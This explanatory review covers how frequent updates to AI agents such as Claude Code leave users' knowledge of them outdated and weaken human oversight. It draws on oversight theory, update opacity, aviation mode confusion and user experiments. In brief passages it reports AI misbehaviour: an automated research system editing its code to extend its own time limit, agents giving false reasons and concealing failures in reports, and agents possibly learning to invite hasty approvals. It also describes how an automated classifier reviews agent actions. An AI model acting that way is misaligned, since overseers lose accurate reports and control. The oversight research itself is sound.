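# How well users understand fast-changing AI tools, and what this means for supervising automated actions

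## What changes in an AI tool and what its supervisor needs to know

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as files, browsers, email or a command line to carry out several steps towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a spreadsheet, an agent can open the spreadsheet, change it and email it to a client. OpenAI added an agent mode to ChatGPT in 2025, and agents began to enter everyday work in 2026. The companies that sell agents expect customers to supervise them, but revise the agents' models, features and settings every few weeks. A customer's knowledge of an agent can therefore go out of date while the customer is still responsible for its actions.

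Passi and Singh's primer *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes an agent as a large language model joined to an action layer. The model breaks the user's goal into a plan, and the action layer carries it out through tools, stored memory and outside services. The model revises the plan when a tool returns an error or a file is missing something. The user therefore hands over both the work and the judgement about how to do it, and the agent's actions can drift from what the user wanted. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for is called overreach. In 2024, for example, Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system for automated research, with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

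Supervision, or oversight, means watching, checking, approving, correcting or stopping what an automated system does. Before the agent starts, a user can restrict the folders it may open, cap the number of tool calls or rework its plan. During the run, the user can watch the steps, stop them, or answer permission prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one action. Afterwards, the user can read the trace, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that the agent shows. Traces tend to be long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

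The amount of this supervision depends on a product's default settings, which apply unless the user changes them. For people who never open the settings, the defaults determine whether a permission prompt appears.

According to Passi and Singh, a person can intervene effectively only if they also know the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. They found that builders supply pause buttons and confirmation prompts more readily than explanations, partly because a prompt is easier to build than a usable explanation of what an agent has done. The knowledge a person needs takes the form of a mental model, which is their working idea of what a system does, how it works and when it fails. A supervisor mainly needs to know which tasks the agent tends to get wrong, what it can access, when it will stop and ask, and whether the rules the user set up earlier still hold. A product update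 can make their knowledge of any of these out of date.

### Five kinds of change

Anthropic keeps dated release notes for Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer (Anthropic, 2026). The autumn 2026 entries include examples of every kind of change a user may encounter.

The most familiar change is a replaced model. On 22 September Anthropic made Claude Opus 5.5 the default Opus model and, on its Pro and Team Standard plans, changed the default from a Sonnet model to an Opus model. Users could see the new name in the model menu, but their beliefs about the model's competence were at risk because the new model may fail at different tasks from the ones they had learnt to check. Choosing a model manually gives limited protection. On 9 November Anthropic moved users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their choice to the current Fable model. The move was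 immediate for Pro and Max subscribers but required the organisation's consent on Team and Enterprise plans. Users could switch back with a command.

Retuned behaviour is harder to spot because the model's name stays the same. Claude Code sends the model a message whenever an automated check refuses one of its actions. For a while, Anthropic used that message to tell the model that a refusal covered the outcome as well as the exact command, but it withdrew the wording on 7 October. A user who didn't read the release notes would probably have learnt of this only by noticing that the agent reacted differently to a refusal. Users who miss such a change have an outdated idea of what the agent does after a person or an automated check refuses an action.

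A new feature or connected tool changes what the agent can reach and whose instructions it follows. From 17 September, terminal sessions began to load the skills and plugins (packaged instructions and add-ons) that the user had enabled on the Claude website, unless the user opted out. The user could see a longer list of skills. On 1 October Anthropic introduced mods, which are plugins that alter the program's deeper behaviour. That month, an "ask me first" rule still covered everything in the session. On 9 November Anthropic let mods make their own tool calls without a permission prompt, even where the user had written a rule requiring one, though rules that forbid an action outright still applied.

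When a default changes, the product behaves differently even for people who have changed nothing themselves. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) announced such a change to its coding assistant on 29 July. Previously, an administrator had to switch on each new model before the organisation's developers could use it. From 26 August, new models arrived switched on, with a single control to opt out. Administrators could see the new policy in the settings for 28 days before it took effect. An administrator who missed it would go on believing that no model reaches the staff without approval, and would be wrong again each time a new model was released.

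The last kind of change is retirement. Users often learn of it through an error. Anthropic set 30 November as the end of the faster mode for Opus 4.8, after which requests for it fail and do not fall back to normal speed. Retirement can also leave behind settings that do nothing. When Anthropic removed an old tool for reading background output on 18 September, two related settings stopped having any effect. Users who had set them still had them on file and could reasonably assume they worked.

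### The Claude Code default, by date

One changed default bears directly on supervision, and Anthropic's own pages make it possible to date each step.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Offered "auto mode" as a research preview on Team plans; by default, Claude Code went on asking before every file write and shell command |
| 10 July | Opened auto mode to all users, as an option |
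| 7 August | Announced auto mode as the coming default on several plans |
| 14 August | Began starting new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode |
| 28 September | Extended the default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, Enterprise included |
| 29 September | Extended it to some scripted runs with no person present |
| 16 October | Reversed the change for scripted runs |
| 22 October | Announced auto mode as the default in most Claude apps, starting the following week |

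The March and July entries come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The entries for 7 August, 14 August and 22 October come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the rest come from the release notes.

Auto mode is a form of automated review in which a second model, instead of the user, decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the second model, called the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic said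 it made the change because of approval fatigue, in which users who see many permission prompts pay less attention and approve without reading. It cited an experiment in which its classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

Users are notified when a session first starts in auto mode by default. According to *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's official instructions as of 24 November, that session shows a message with a link. In a terminal, the message appears once, at the top of the session; in the editor VS Code, it stays on the opening screen until the user dismisses it. After that, the status bar shows which mode is on. On the plans affected first, users who had chosen another starting mode were asked once whether to switch, and kept their setting if they declined. For the October extension to the other apps, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators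 but mentioned no equivalent for individual subscribers. It announced the extension in an update at the top of the August article, which people who had read it in August had little reason to revisit.

The change did not affect users with a pinned default or teams whose administrator had set one centrally. Organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most edits, commands and network requests. People running an old enough version of the program also still start in Manual mode.

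In August Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and announced a plan to make it the default within about a month. Manual mode was still the Enterprise default in the 23 September copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, but auto mode is the default for every plan in the 28 September release notes and the November instructions. An Enterprise developer who opens Claude Code in a terminal or in VS Code today starts in auto mode, unless the developer or an administrator has chosen otherwise or the HIPAA exemption applies. In the other Claude apps, Enterprise organisations keep the old default until after their administrators receive the promised email, for which Anthropic gave no date.

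A user who last read the instructions in July expects Claude Code to stop before it edits a file or runs a command, and may leave the desk because of that. In July, a quiet screen usually meant that the agent was reading or had finished. In November, it may just as easily mean that the agent is halfway through rewriting the project. The user may also wrongly assume that old permissions still apply. Auto mode suspends a rule that allows all Python commands, because such a rule would let commands skip the classifier, and Manual mode restores it.

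The keys that cycle to auto mode now switch to it without confirmation. In mid-June, according to the version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* at the time, they brought up an opt-in prompt until the user accepted it. The setting names can also confuse users, because the value "default" in a settings file selects Manual mode, which is no longer the default.

Some beliefs from July are still correct. If a user has set a rule requiring a prompt before a particular command, the prompt still appears in auto mode. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

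Knowledge of auto mode also goes out of date. A user who studied it carefully at launch would now be wrong about one of its more consequential rules. In its earlier engineering article, Anthropic listed pushing code straight to the main branch, the shared official copy of a project, among the actions the classifier should block. By 24 November, Anthropic listed pushes to any branch of the current project, including main, as allowed by default, subject to checks on what the push contains.

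The change also reached Anthropic's products on different dates. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed automatic approval as the default in the newer version of the browser side panel by 30 August, more than seven weeks before the October announcement. Under manual approval, the classic panel showed a plan for the user to approve before work began. The newer version dropped that step, so it starts work and asks for approval action by action. Anthropic also renamed two of the three modes. "Ask before acting", for example, became "Manually approve".

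### How often releases come

Claude Code had 26 releases in October 2026, spread over 21 days of the month. Releases were also frequent in the spring. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) started at version 2.1.83, and its digest for 1 to 5 June covered versions 2.1.158 to 2.1.165 (Anthropic, 2026). Between 22 September and 9 November, the company also introduced four new default models, one in each of its model families.

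Most of these changes have nothing to do with supervision. The notes for 24 September, for example, include a fix to the position of the mascot's feet in the start-up banner. The new default for every plan appears in the entry for 28 September, as one line among about 25. Supervisors who want to keep up therefore have to pick out the relevant changes as well as read the notes.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison of its own agent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the versions available on 17 July. When Anthropic published the comparison three weeks later, it had to add that OpenAI had released a new version of its automated review the week before, which could change the results. If paid evaluators cannot keep a comparison current for a month, an ordinary user has little chance of doing so alone. Advance notice also varies. GitHub gave administrators 28 days before its new default took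 effect, while Anthropic gave Claude Code users seven.

### From a changed tool to failed supervision

Fast releases do not by themselves show that anyone supervises badly. For outdated knowledge to do harm, four things have to happen in order:

1. The tool changes.
2. The user does not learn of it.
3. The user's picture of the tool is now wrong on a point that matters to the task.
4. Supervision fails: the user approves, overlooks or leaves unwatched an action that an accurate picture would have led them to stop.

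Release notes settle the first link but provide little evidence about the second. A silent update is a change to a deployed AI tool that users are not told about, or not told about usefully. The August change to Claude Code was not silent in the literal sense, because a notice appeared on the screen. Finding out whether a message shown once in a terminal informs anybody requires evidence from its readers.

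The third link depends on the direction of the mistake. A user who wrongly thinks the agent will ask first is exposed to actions they didn't approve, while one who wrongly thinks it never asks will probably watch it more closely than necessary. The fourth link is the hardest to establish, because people who understand the tool perfectly can also fail to supervise it, for example through approval fatigue, and because an automated check may stop an action that an ill-informed user would have let through. Showing that outdated knowledge made the difference requires comparing how people who know how the tool works now and people who know only how it used to work respond to the same risky action.

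## Theories of why outdated knowledge weakens supervision

An outdated understanding of an agent does harm only when it changes what the supervisor does or fails to do. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have explained how this can happen, some of them decades before AI agents existed. Some attribute the problem to what supervisors know about the tool, others to how little practice supervisors get at the work itself.

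### The conditions of effective oversight

Passi and Singh use the example of a pause button to show why intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. To recognise that something is going wrong, a user has to see the agent's steps and have an idea of what the right steps would be. The user must then press the button in time, and it must actually stop the agent. These conditions apply to reliable intervention, since someone who stops an agent out of general nervousness will sometimes prevent an accident by luck, and someone who refuses every request will prevent most accidents but get little work out of the agent.

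Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the philosophy of moral responsibility. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they define an overseer as effective if and only if the person has all of the following:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would achieve;
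- self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

Epistemic access covers both knowledge and observation from Passi and Singh's list, and causal power roughly matches control. Their list has no counterpart to self-control or fitting intentions, which help to separate outdated knowledge from other causes of failure. An exhausted user who approves requests without reading them mainly lacks self-control. A user who leaves the desk because Claude Code used to stop and ask may be alert, well-meaning and able to interrupt it, lacking only epistemic access.

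An update can also take away a person's causal power. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, as causal power because they only seem to give the person influence. The two Claude Code settings that stopped having any effect in September became pseudo-options for anyone who still relied on them.

This account is a definition, so no experiment could refute it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different systems require different amounts of knowledge. They add that an overseer's knowledge need not be perfect and that effectiveness comes in degrees. It therefore remains an open question how outdated a supervisor's knowledge can safely be, and the answer will differ from task to task.

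The definition's first three conditions are also proposed as conditions for moral responsibility. On this account, a user who missed a harmful action because of an update nobody mentioned may not be morally responsible for it, even if an employer thinks otherwise. The conditions may also affect one another. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash. This result concerns how much participants felt they knew, which may differ from what they actually knew.

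### Update opacity

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes update opacity, one way a person can lose epistemic access. It occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, its current version gives output *y* for input *x* when an earlier version gave a different output *z* for the same input.

Two kinds of opacity in neural networks are better known than update opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference opacity means that they cannot say why the model gives output *y* for input *x*. Hatherley treats update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity that concerns the difference between two versions of a model. Tools that explain a model's answers do little to reduce update opacity because they describe only the current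 version.

People can often work well with a model they cannot explain, because they learn from its record which cases it handles well. After an update, they still cannot explain its answers, and its record has become weaker evidence. Hatherley's argument runs as follows:

1. Users learn through repeated use when to accept a system's output.
2. An update can change the output in cases they have learnt, and can make some of those outputs worse even if the average improves.
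3. Users who cannot see why an output changed cannot tell whether the change is an improvement.
4. Some therefore defer to the new version, out of exhaustion or because they assume that newer means better, and users in general may take longer to relearn when to trust it.

The early steps of this theory have experimental support. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted people's mental models of the AI and lowered the joint performance of people and AI until people relearnt the system. Hatherley also predicts that opacity lengthens this relearning, but offers no measurement of the effect.

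Hatherley worries more about unexplained changes in machine learning systems than in human experts' views, because people can ask an expert to explain a change of mind, a minor update can alter a model's behaviour dramatically, and one model may influence millions of decisions. One might object that this is a double standard, since doctors also change their minds and medical bodies revise their guidelines, often without colleagues knowing why. Hatherley accepts that these changes do harm too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, shifting advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful.

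The point about asking for an explanation is weaker for AI agents because they will answer questions about their own conduct, but their answers are poor evidence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions and can write reports that conceal failures. Language models can also respond differently to the same request without an update, so a user cannot conclude from a single odd result that the tool has changed.

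Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, loosen the original definition. In their reading, users can "say why" an output changed if they understand enough to identify the relevant reason, communicate it and act on it. A full account of the mechanism is unnecessary. Ferrario and Hatherley then distinguish three ways in which users can fall short of this:

- The information does not exist in a usable form, because nobody logged the change or kept what a comparison would require.
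- The information exists but does not reach the user in time. It may sit in technical documentation or be scattered across departments. The one-line notice of Claude Code's new default could easily have failed to reach users in this way.
- The information reaches the user, who cannot use it because it is too detailed, too abstract or too technical. A doctor gains nothing from hearing that overnight retraining shifted a model's weights.

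These failures need different remedies. Longer release notes might help with missing information, but they would make it harder for users to find and absorb what matters.

Ferrario and Hatherley also extend the idea from models to whole systems, including changes to interfaces, thresholds and oversight procedures. The extension is necessary for AI agents because Hatherley's original definition, which compares a model's outputs, does not cover changes such as Anthropic making auto mode the default. The model could have proposed the same command as the day before, but the change affected whether the user would see a request before the command ran.

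### A stroke doctor after an update

Ferrario and Hatherley work through a hypothetical case from emergency medicine. A system uses a patient's brain scans, age, stroke score and time of first symptoms to recommend treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist stroke centre, or monitoring and reassessing them. Doctors have minutes to act and no time to study the model. Over eight months they have learnt when its recommendations are reliable and how to fit its warnings into their routine.

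Then a firmware upgrade changes the hospital network's scanners. The provider retrains the model on newer cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall accuracy rises slightly, and the system stays within its regulatory limits. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer more often. A doctor who had learnt to treat a transfer recommendation for such a patient as a strong warning, because it was unusual, would now read too much into it.

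Four days after an update to a hospital's AI system, a junior doctor who does not know about the update orders monitoring for a patient who needs a transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the provider alert doctors on screen when a change passes a set threshold. Developers could also try to preserve the answers that the old version got right, which is called update compatibility.

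The case shows how a system can improve on average while a user's learnt trust no longer matches how it behaves. It does not establish that the doctor's ignorance caused the mistake, because Ferrario and Hatherley do not say what the doctor would have decided after seeing an alert. A rushed doctor might have accepted the recommendation anyway.

### The irony of automation

The worry that supervisors become less familiar with their machines is much older than machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, where designers automated the tasks they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial while taking away the practice the operator needs.

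Bainbridge argues that manual skills deteriorate without use. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. Yet operators take over from the automation when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have had the least practice. They also need a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get it, but an operator who has to step in suddenly must act without it.

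Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An operator also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it makes them faster, and using more factors, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, Bainbridge concludes, the operator has "an impossible task".

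Experiments support this argument's claim that attention is limited, but its concern that later generations of operators would lack the skills of those who had once run the plants by hand was a forecast.

An update makes some of what users know wrong, even if they remember it perfectly well. This differs from the problem Bainbridge described, in which operators gradually forget things that are still true. One problem can worsen the other, because people who only watch a tool get less feedback than people who still do part of the work, and so have fewer chances to notice that it has begun to behave differently.

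### Mode confusion

Aviation researchers studied a closely related problem after airliners acquired flight computers with many modes. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input, and a mode error is an action that suits one mode while the machine is in another. Early devices, such as word processors, changed mode only when the user told them to. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that cockpit automation can change mode by itself, for example on reaching a set altitude. Pilots can therefore go wrong by doing nothing, because they do not realise they need to step in. Sarter and Woods use the term mode awareness for a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

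The crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990 illustrates the danger. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier. Because it was that close, the change put the aircraft into a mode called Open Descent, in which the engines went to idle and the automation ignored altitude limits programmed earlier. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

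Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that tested their understanding of the automation. During an aborted take-off, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, so they did not disengage it. When asked afterwards, 15% of those pilots could describe the active settings correctly, so they had the knowledge but had not applied it under pressure. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of the four was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. In another test, the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision, and 14 of them believed that at least one inappropriate method would work.

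Sarter and Woods blame faulty mental models and displays that make the automation's state hard to read. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, separates three sources of trouble: misidentifying the current mode, failing to grasp what it is doing, and failing to predict what comes next. A Claude Code user could make all three mistakes:

- The user believes the session is in Manual mode when it is in auto mode.
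- The user knows it is in auto mode, but believes that auto mode still blocks every push to the main branch.
- The user does not foresee that repeated blocks will make the program go back to asking.

An update can cause the second mistake even in a careful user, because the name in the status bar stays the same while the rules behind it change. Sarter and Woods's simulator study shows that trained professionals struggle to supervise automation with many modes. It is reasonable to infer that changing what the modes mean makes supervision harder still, but the study did not test this, since its modes kept the same meanings throughout.

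### Does supervising agents wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. They argue that extended use of agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires, or in their phrase, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi co-wrote both this paper and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so their agreement does not count as independent support. The argument has five steps:

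1. Testing before release and checking final outputs both miss errors, so a person has to supervise agents while they run.
2. This demands more than people can sustain. Users must pursue their own goal, judge each request as an expert would, and follow a long and rapid stream of plans, tool calls and results. Many fall back on quick, habitual judgements.
3. Extended use gives people less practice in critical thinking and in the task itself, so their ability in both declines.
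4. People then supervise through shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
5. If companies train agents on user approval, hasty approvals count as success. The agents may then learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that invite more hasty approvals.

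The argument depends most on the third step, and the evidence for it is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss from automation and AI use, developers' accounts of losing focus, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would measure how well the same supervisors catch errors before and after months of working with agents, and compare them with people who had worked without agents. The fifth step is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential.

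This conclusion seems to conflict with a finding from the cockpit studies that pilots with more experience of the automation managed it better. Both can be true because supervisors draw on knowledge of the tool and knowledge of the task. Knowledge of the tool grows with use, but an update can make it outdated. Knowledge of the task, such as what a correct set of accounts looks like, stays valid after updates but may fade if the agent does all the work. An accountant who knows the books well can catch a wrong total from any version of an agent, but couldn't tell from that knowledge that the agent no longer asks before it sends an email.

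### Objections and replies

People may learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise as a plan unfolds. They add that agents' capabilities are growing too fast for people to adjust. The difference between the tools is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. In the experiments that Hatherley cites, performance recovered once users had relearnt the system, which suggests that they can.

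The dispute then depends on how quickly users relearn an agent compared with how often it changes. If a user needs two weeks to relearn an agent after each change that affects supervision, their understanding is wrong up to a fifth of the time when such changes come every ten weeks, and they never catch up when changes come every two weeks. Researchers could measure both the relearning time and the interval between changes, provided they counted only releases that affect supervision.

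A second objection is that supervisors need to know a tool's limits but not its mechanisms. Under computational reliabilism, a formal version of this view in philosophy, a belief that results from a reliable computer simulation is justified even if the person who holds it does not understand the simulation. Hatherley replies that a system's reliability varies. It may outperform doctors across a whole population but do worse for patients with a particular disease. A better model also does not guarantee that the person using it will make better decisions.

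Much of this objection still holds after the reply. Sterz and colleagues require only sufficient knowledge, and Ferrario and Hatherley explicitly do not require a full account of the mechanism. A Claude Code user needs to know which actions the classifier now lets through, but not how it works. Updates change these limits too, so the objection reduces what supervisors must keep up with but does not eliminate it. Whether a short, current list of limits would be enough is an empirical question, and the pilots who knew the right settings but failed to use them are a reason for caution.

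Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations, traces and logs are necessary, but doubt that they are enough. People need attention and critical judgement to use an explanation, and an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. Better displays also don't shorten shifts. This last point supports organisational measures such as breaks and rotation, but it doesn't count against giving clear notice that something has changed.

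The most far-reaching objection is that better agents will make fewer errors for people to catch, and that well-aligned ones may eventually need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take, and that regulations require oversight now. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often but still fail sometimes, and they warn that reliable agents are harder to oversee because users grow complacent. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to shift their attention elsewhere when a system performs well. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to act.

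These replies explain why people would miss a larger share of a better agent's errors, but the number they miss could still fall. If an agent makes 100 errors and its user catches half, 50 get through. If an improved version makes 10 errors and the user catches none, only 10 get through. Total harm would rise only if the remaining errors were much more damaging, or if users responded to the improvement by giving the agent more work and wider access. Whether either happens is an empirical question.

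## Experiments on whether people notice that an AI has changed

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for the problem facing users who wonder why a tool now answers differently. These users have already noticed a change. Researchers have tested whether people notice by changing an AI system partway through a task, then measuring how well people worked with it or what they believed about it. Most of these systems gave advice or search results and took no actions of their own, so the experiments are mainly evidence about whether users learn of a change and whether their mental models become wrong.

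### A more accurate AI and a less successful team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) paid workers to play an online game in which they classified box-like objects as defective or not, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

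At first Marvin was right 80% of the time. A worker who accepted everything would break even over 100 objects, gaining $3.20 and losing $3.20. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so practice could not make anyone better at spotting defects. Workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. Its failures followed a rule, such as getting every blue square wrong, and the game showed the payoff after each choice. A worker who knew that rule would compute the blue squares, accept everything else and earn $3.20.

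Each worker handled 150 objects. At the 75th, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. In one group, the new version failed only on some of the objects that the old one had mislabelled, such as small blue squares. This group's results improved. In another group, the new version also failed on objects that the old one had labelled correctly. This group did worse than workers whose AI had never changed, although its AI was now more accurate. These workers' results settled down again once they had relearned when to trust Marvin.

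The size of the loss depends on the payoffs, since one wrong acceptance cancelled the gains from four right ones. Unlike many users of AI agents, the workers also saw the result of every decision immediately and dealt with failures that followed a short rule. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learn an AI's failures less easily when the rule is longer or has random exceptions.

### Measuring compatibility

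Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) ÷ Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and the sums run over all test cases x. A equals 1 if a version's recommendation is right and 0 if wrong. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new version fails on every case the old one got right.

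Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. Its user has learnt which ones, accepts its answers there, and works out the other 20 alone, getting 15 right. The developer then releases a version that is right on 90 cases, but on only 72 of the original 80. Its compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. If the user's habits stay the same, the results are as follows:

| Cases | Old AI right | New AI right | Team right before | Team right after |
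|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 where the user accepts the AI's answer | 80 | 72 | 80 | 72 |
| 20 that the user solves alone | 0 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| All 100 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 87 |

The team's score drops from 95 to 87, three below what the new AI would score alone. The user accepts eight new errors and never uses the AI's answers on the 18 cases it has learnt to solve. With these habits, the team scores 80C + 15, regardless of the new version's overall accuracy. Even if the AI could solve all 20 of the cases that the user handles alone, the team would still score 87.

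A user who had fully relearnt when the AI is right would accept its 90 right answers and work on the other ten. If the user still got three in four of those right, the team would score 97 or 98. In this example, the update raises the team's score by two or three cases if the user has caught up and lowers it by eight if not.

New errors hurt some users more than others. Someone who had always checked the eight affected cases would lose nothing. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define local compatibility, which is measured only on the cases where a particular user trusts the AI.

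Ordinary training does little to preserve a model's earlier correct answers. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Predictions improved on every task, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for predicting death in hospital. These figures do not estimate the compatibility of commercial AI releases, because few updates multiply the training data by 25. Developers can train for compatibility, though high levels of it may reduce accuracy.

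### Swapping a model without notice

In the Marvin game, workers could suspect a change when they began to lose money, but many users get no such signal. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people could detect a change from a system's output alone.

In one experiment, 252 people recruited online tried to identify soldiers and others in portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, a participant saw one portrait and a ranked list of similar faces, compared at least three of them side by side with the portrait, and decided whether any showed the same person. The list came from one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, one from 2017 and the other from 2021. The software picked the model at random for each trial and did not show participants which one it had picked.

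With the same settings, the older model returned 378 faces on average and the newer one 20. The newer model found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the older one, and ranked them higher.

From the second trial on, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous trial. To help them, a screen showed the number of results, the response time and their own accuracy rating for both trials. They were right in 48.87% of 1,764 judgements.

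| What had happened | Answered "changed" | Answered "same" |
|---|---|---|
| The model had changed | 56.98% | 43.02% |
| The model had not changed | 61.62% | 38.38% |

Participants in the study by Mohanty and colleagues showed no ability to tell whether the model had changed. They answered "changed" slightly more often when it had stayed the same than when it had changed. The paper concludes that they were better at identifying a change than at recognising that nothing had changed, but this gap reflects a general tendency to answer "changed". The percentages imply that the model had changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so someone who answered "changed" every time would have done better than the participants did.

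Participants relied mainly on how accurate the results seemed. Neither response time nor the number of results reliably predicted their answers, even though the researchers had added a 12-second delay in some conditions and the typical lists differed in length by a factor of almost 20. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the main effect, linking a larger difference in perceived accuracy to more "changed" answers in one passage and to less frequent detection of a switch in another. The test was also difficult because nearly every trial used a new portrait, so participants who got worse results could not easily tell whether the model or the portrait was the cause. People who use an AI tool for varied work have the same difficulty.

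Participants' ratings reflected some of the difference in quality. Without knowing which model they were rating, they gave the newer one an average of 34 for accuracy and the older one 18, on a scale from −100 to 100. Average ratings from many users can therefore reveal a change that individual users cannot identify.

The better model barely improved participants' decisions:

| Participants' results | Older model | Newer model |
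|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the matches they declared that were correct | 80.59% | 81.10% |
| Recall: share of the correct matches in the list that they found | 56.05% | 62.64% |
| False positive rate: wrong matches they declared when the list held no correct one | 25.40% | 27.5% |

Only the rise in recall was statistically significant. That rise probably understates the newer model's benefit, because this measure of recall excludes correct matches that a model left off the list. The other two figures matter more for supervision. When the list contained no correct match, participants wrongly accepted faces at about the same rate with both models.

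Participants' behaviour depended more on which model they were using than on whether they thought it had changed. With the newer model, they scrolled through about 12 fewer results, finished each search about 17 seconds sooner and were more likely to declare a match. Believing that the model had changed led to almost no extra checking. Participants who believed this scrolled through two more results but made no more comparisons and spent no more time.

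*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people learn from feedback about an AI, distinguishes cases in which feedback leaves a person's belief unchanged, changes it too little, or changes it without affecting how much the person relies on the AI. Mohanty and colleagues' participants resemble the last group, since they reported a change but behaved much as before. A notice could therefore inform people without making them more careful.

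The experiment could have underestimated or overestimated how often people notice changes in ordinary use. Eight trials gave participants little time to learn either model, and a person who has used a tool every day for months may notice more. But the researchers asked about a change after every trial, while most people at work have no one prompting them to consider whether their software has changed.

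### Regular users who knew about the new model

Mohanty and colleagues also studied people with more experience. Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying historical portraits, added the newer model in April 2023 and let users switch between it and the older one. Ten regular users each investigated ten photographs over two weeks and kept a diary. They knew that one model was new, but the researchers told them nothing about how it differed.

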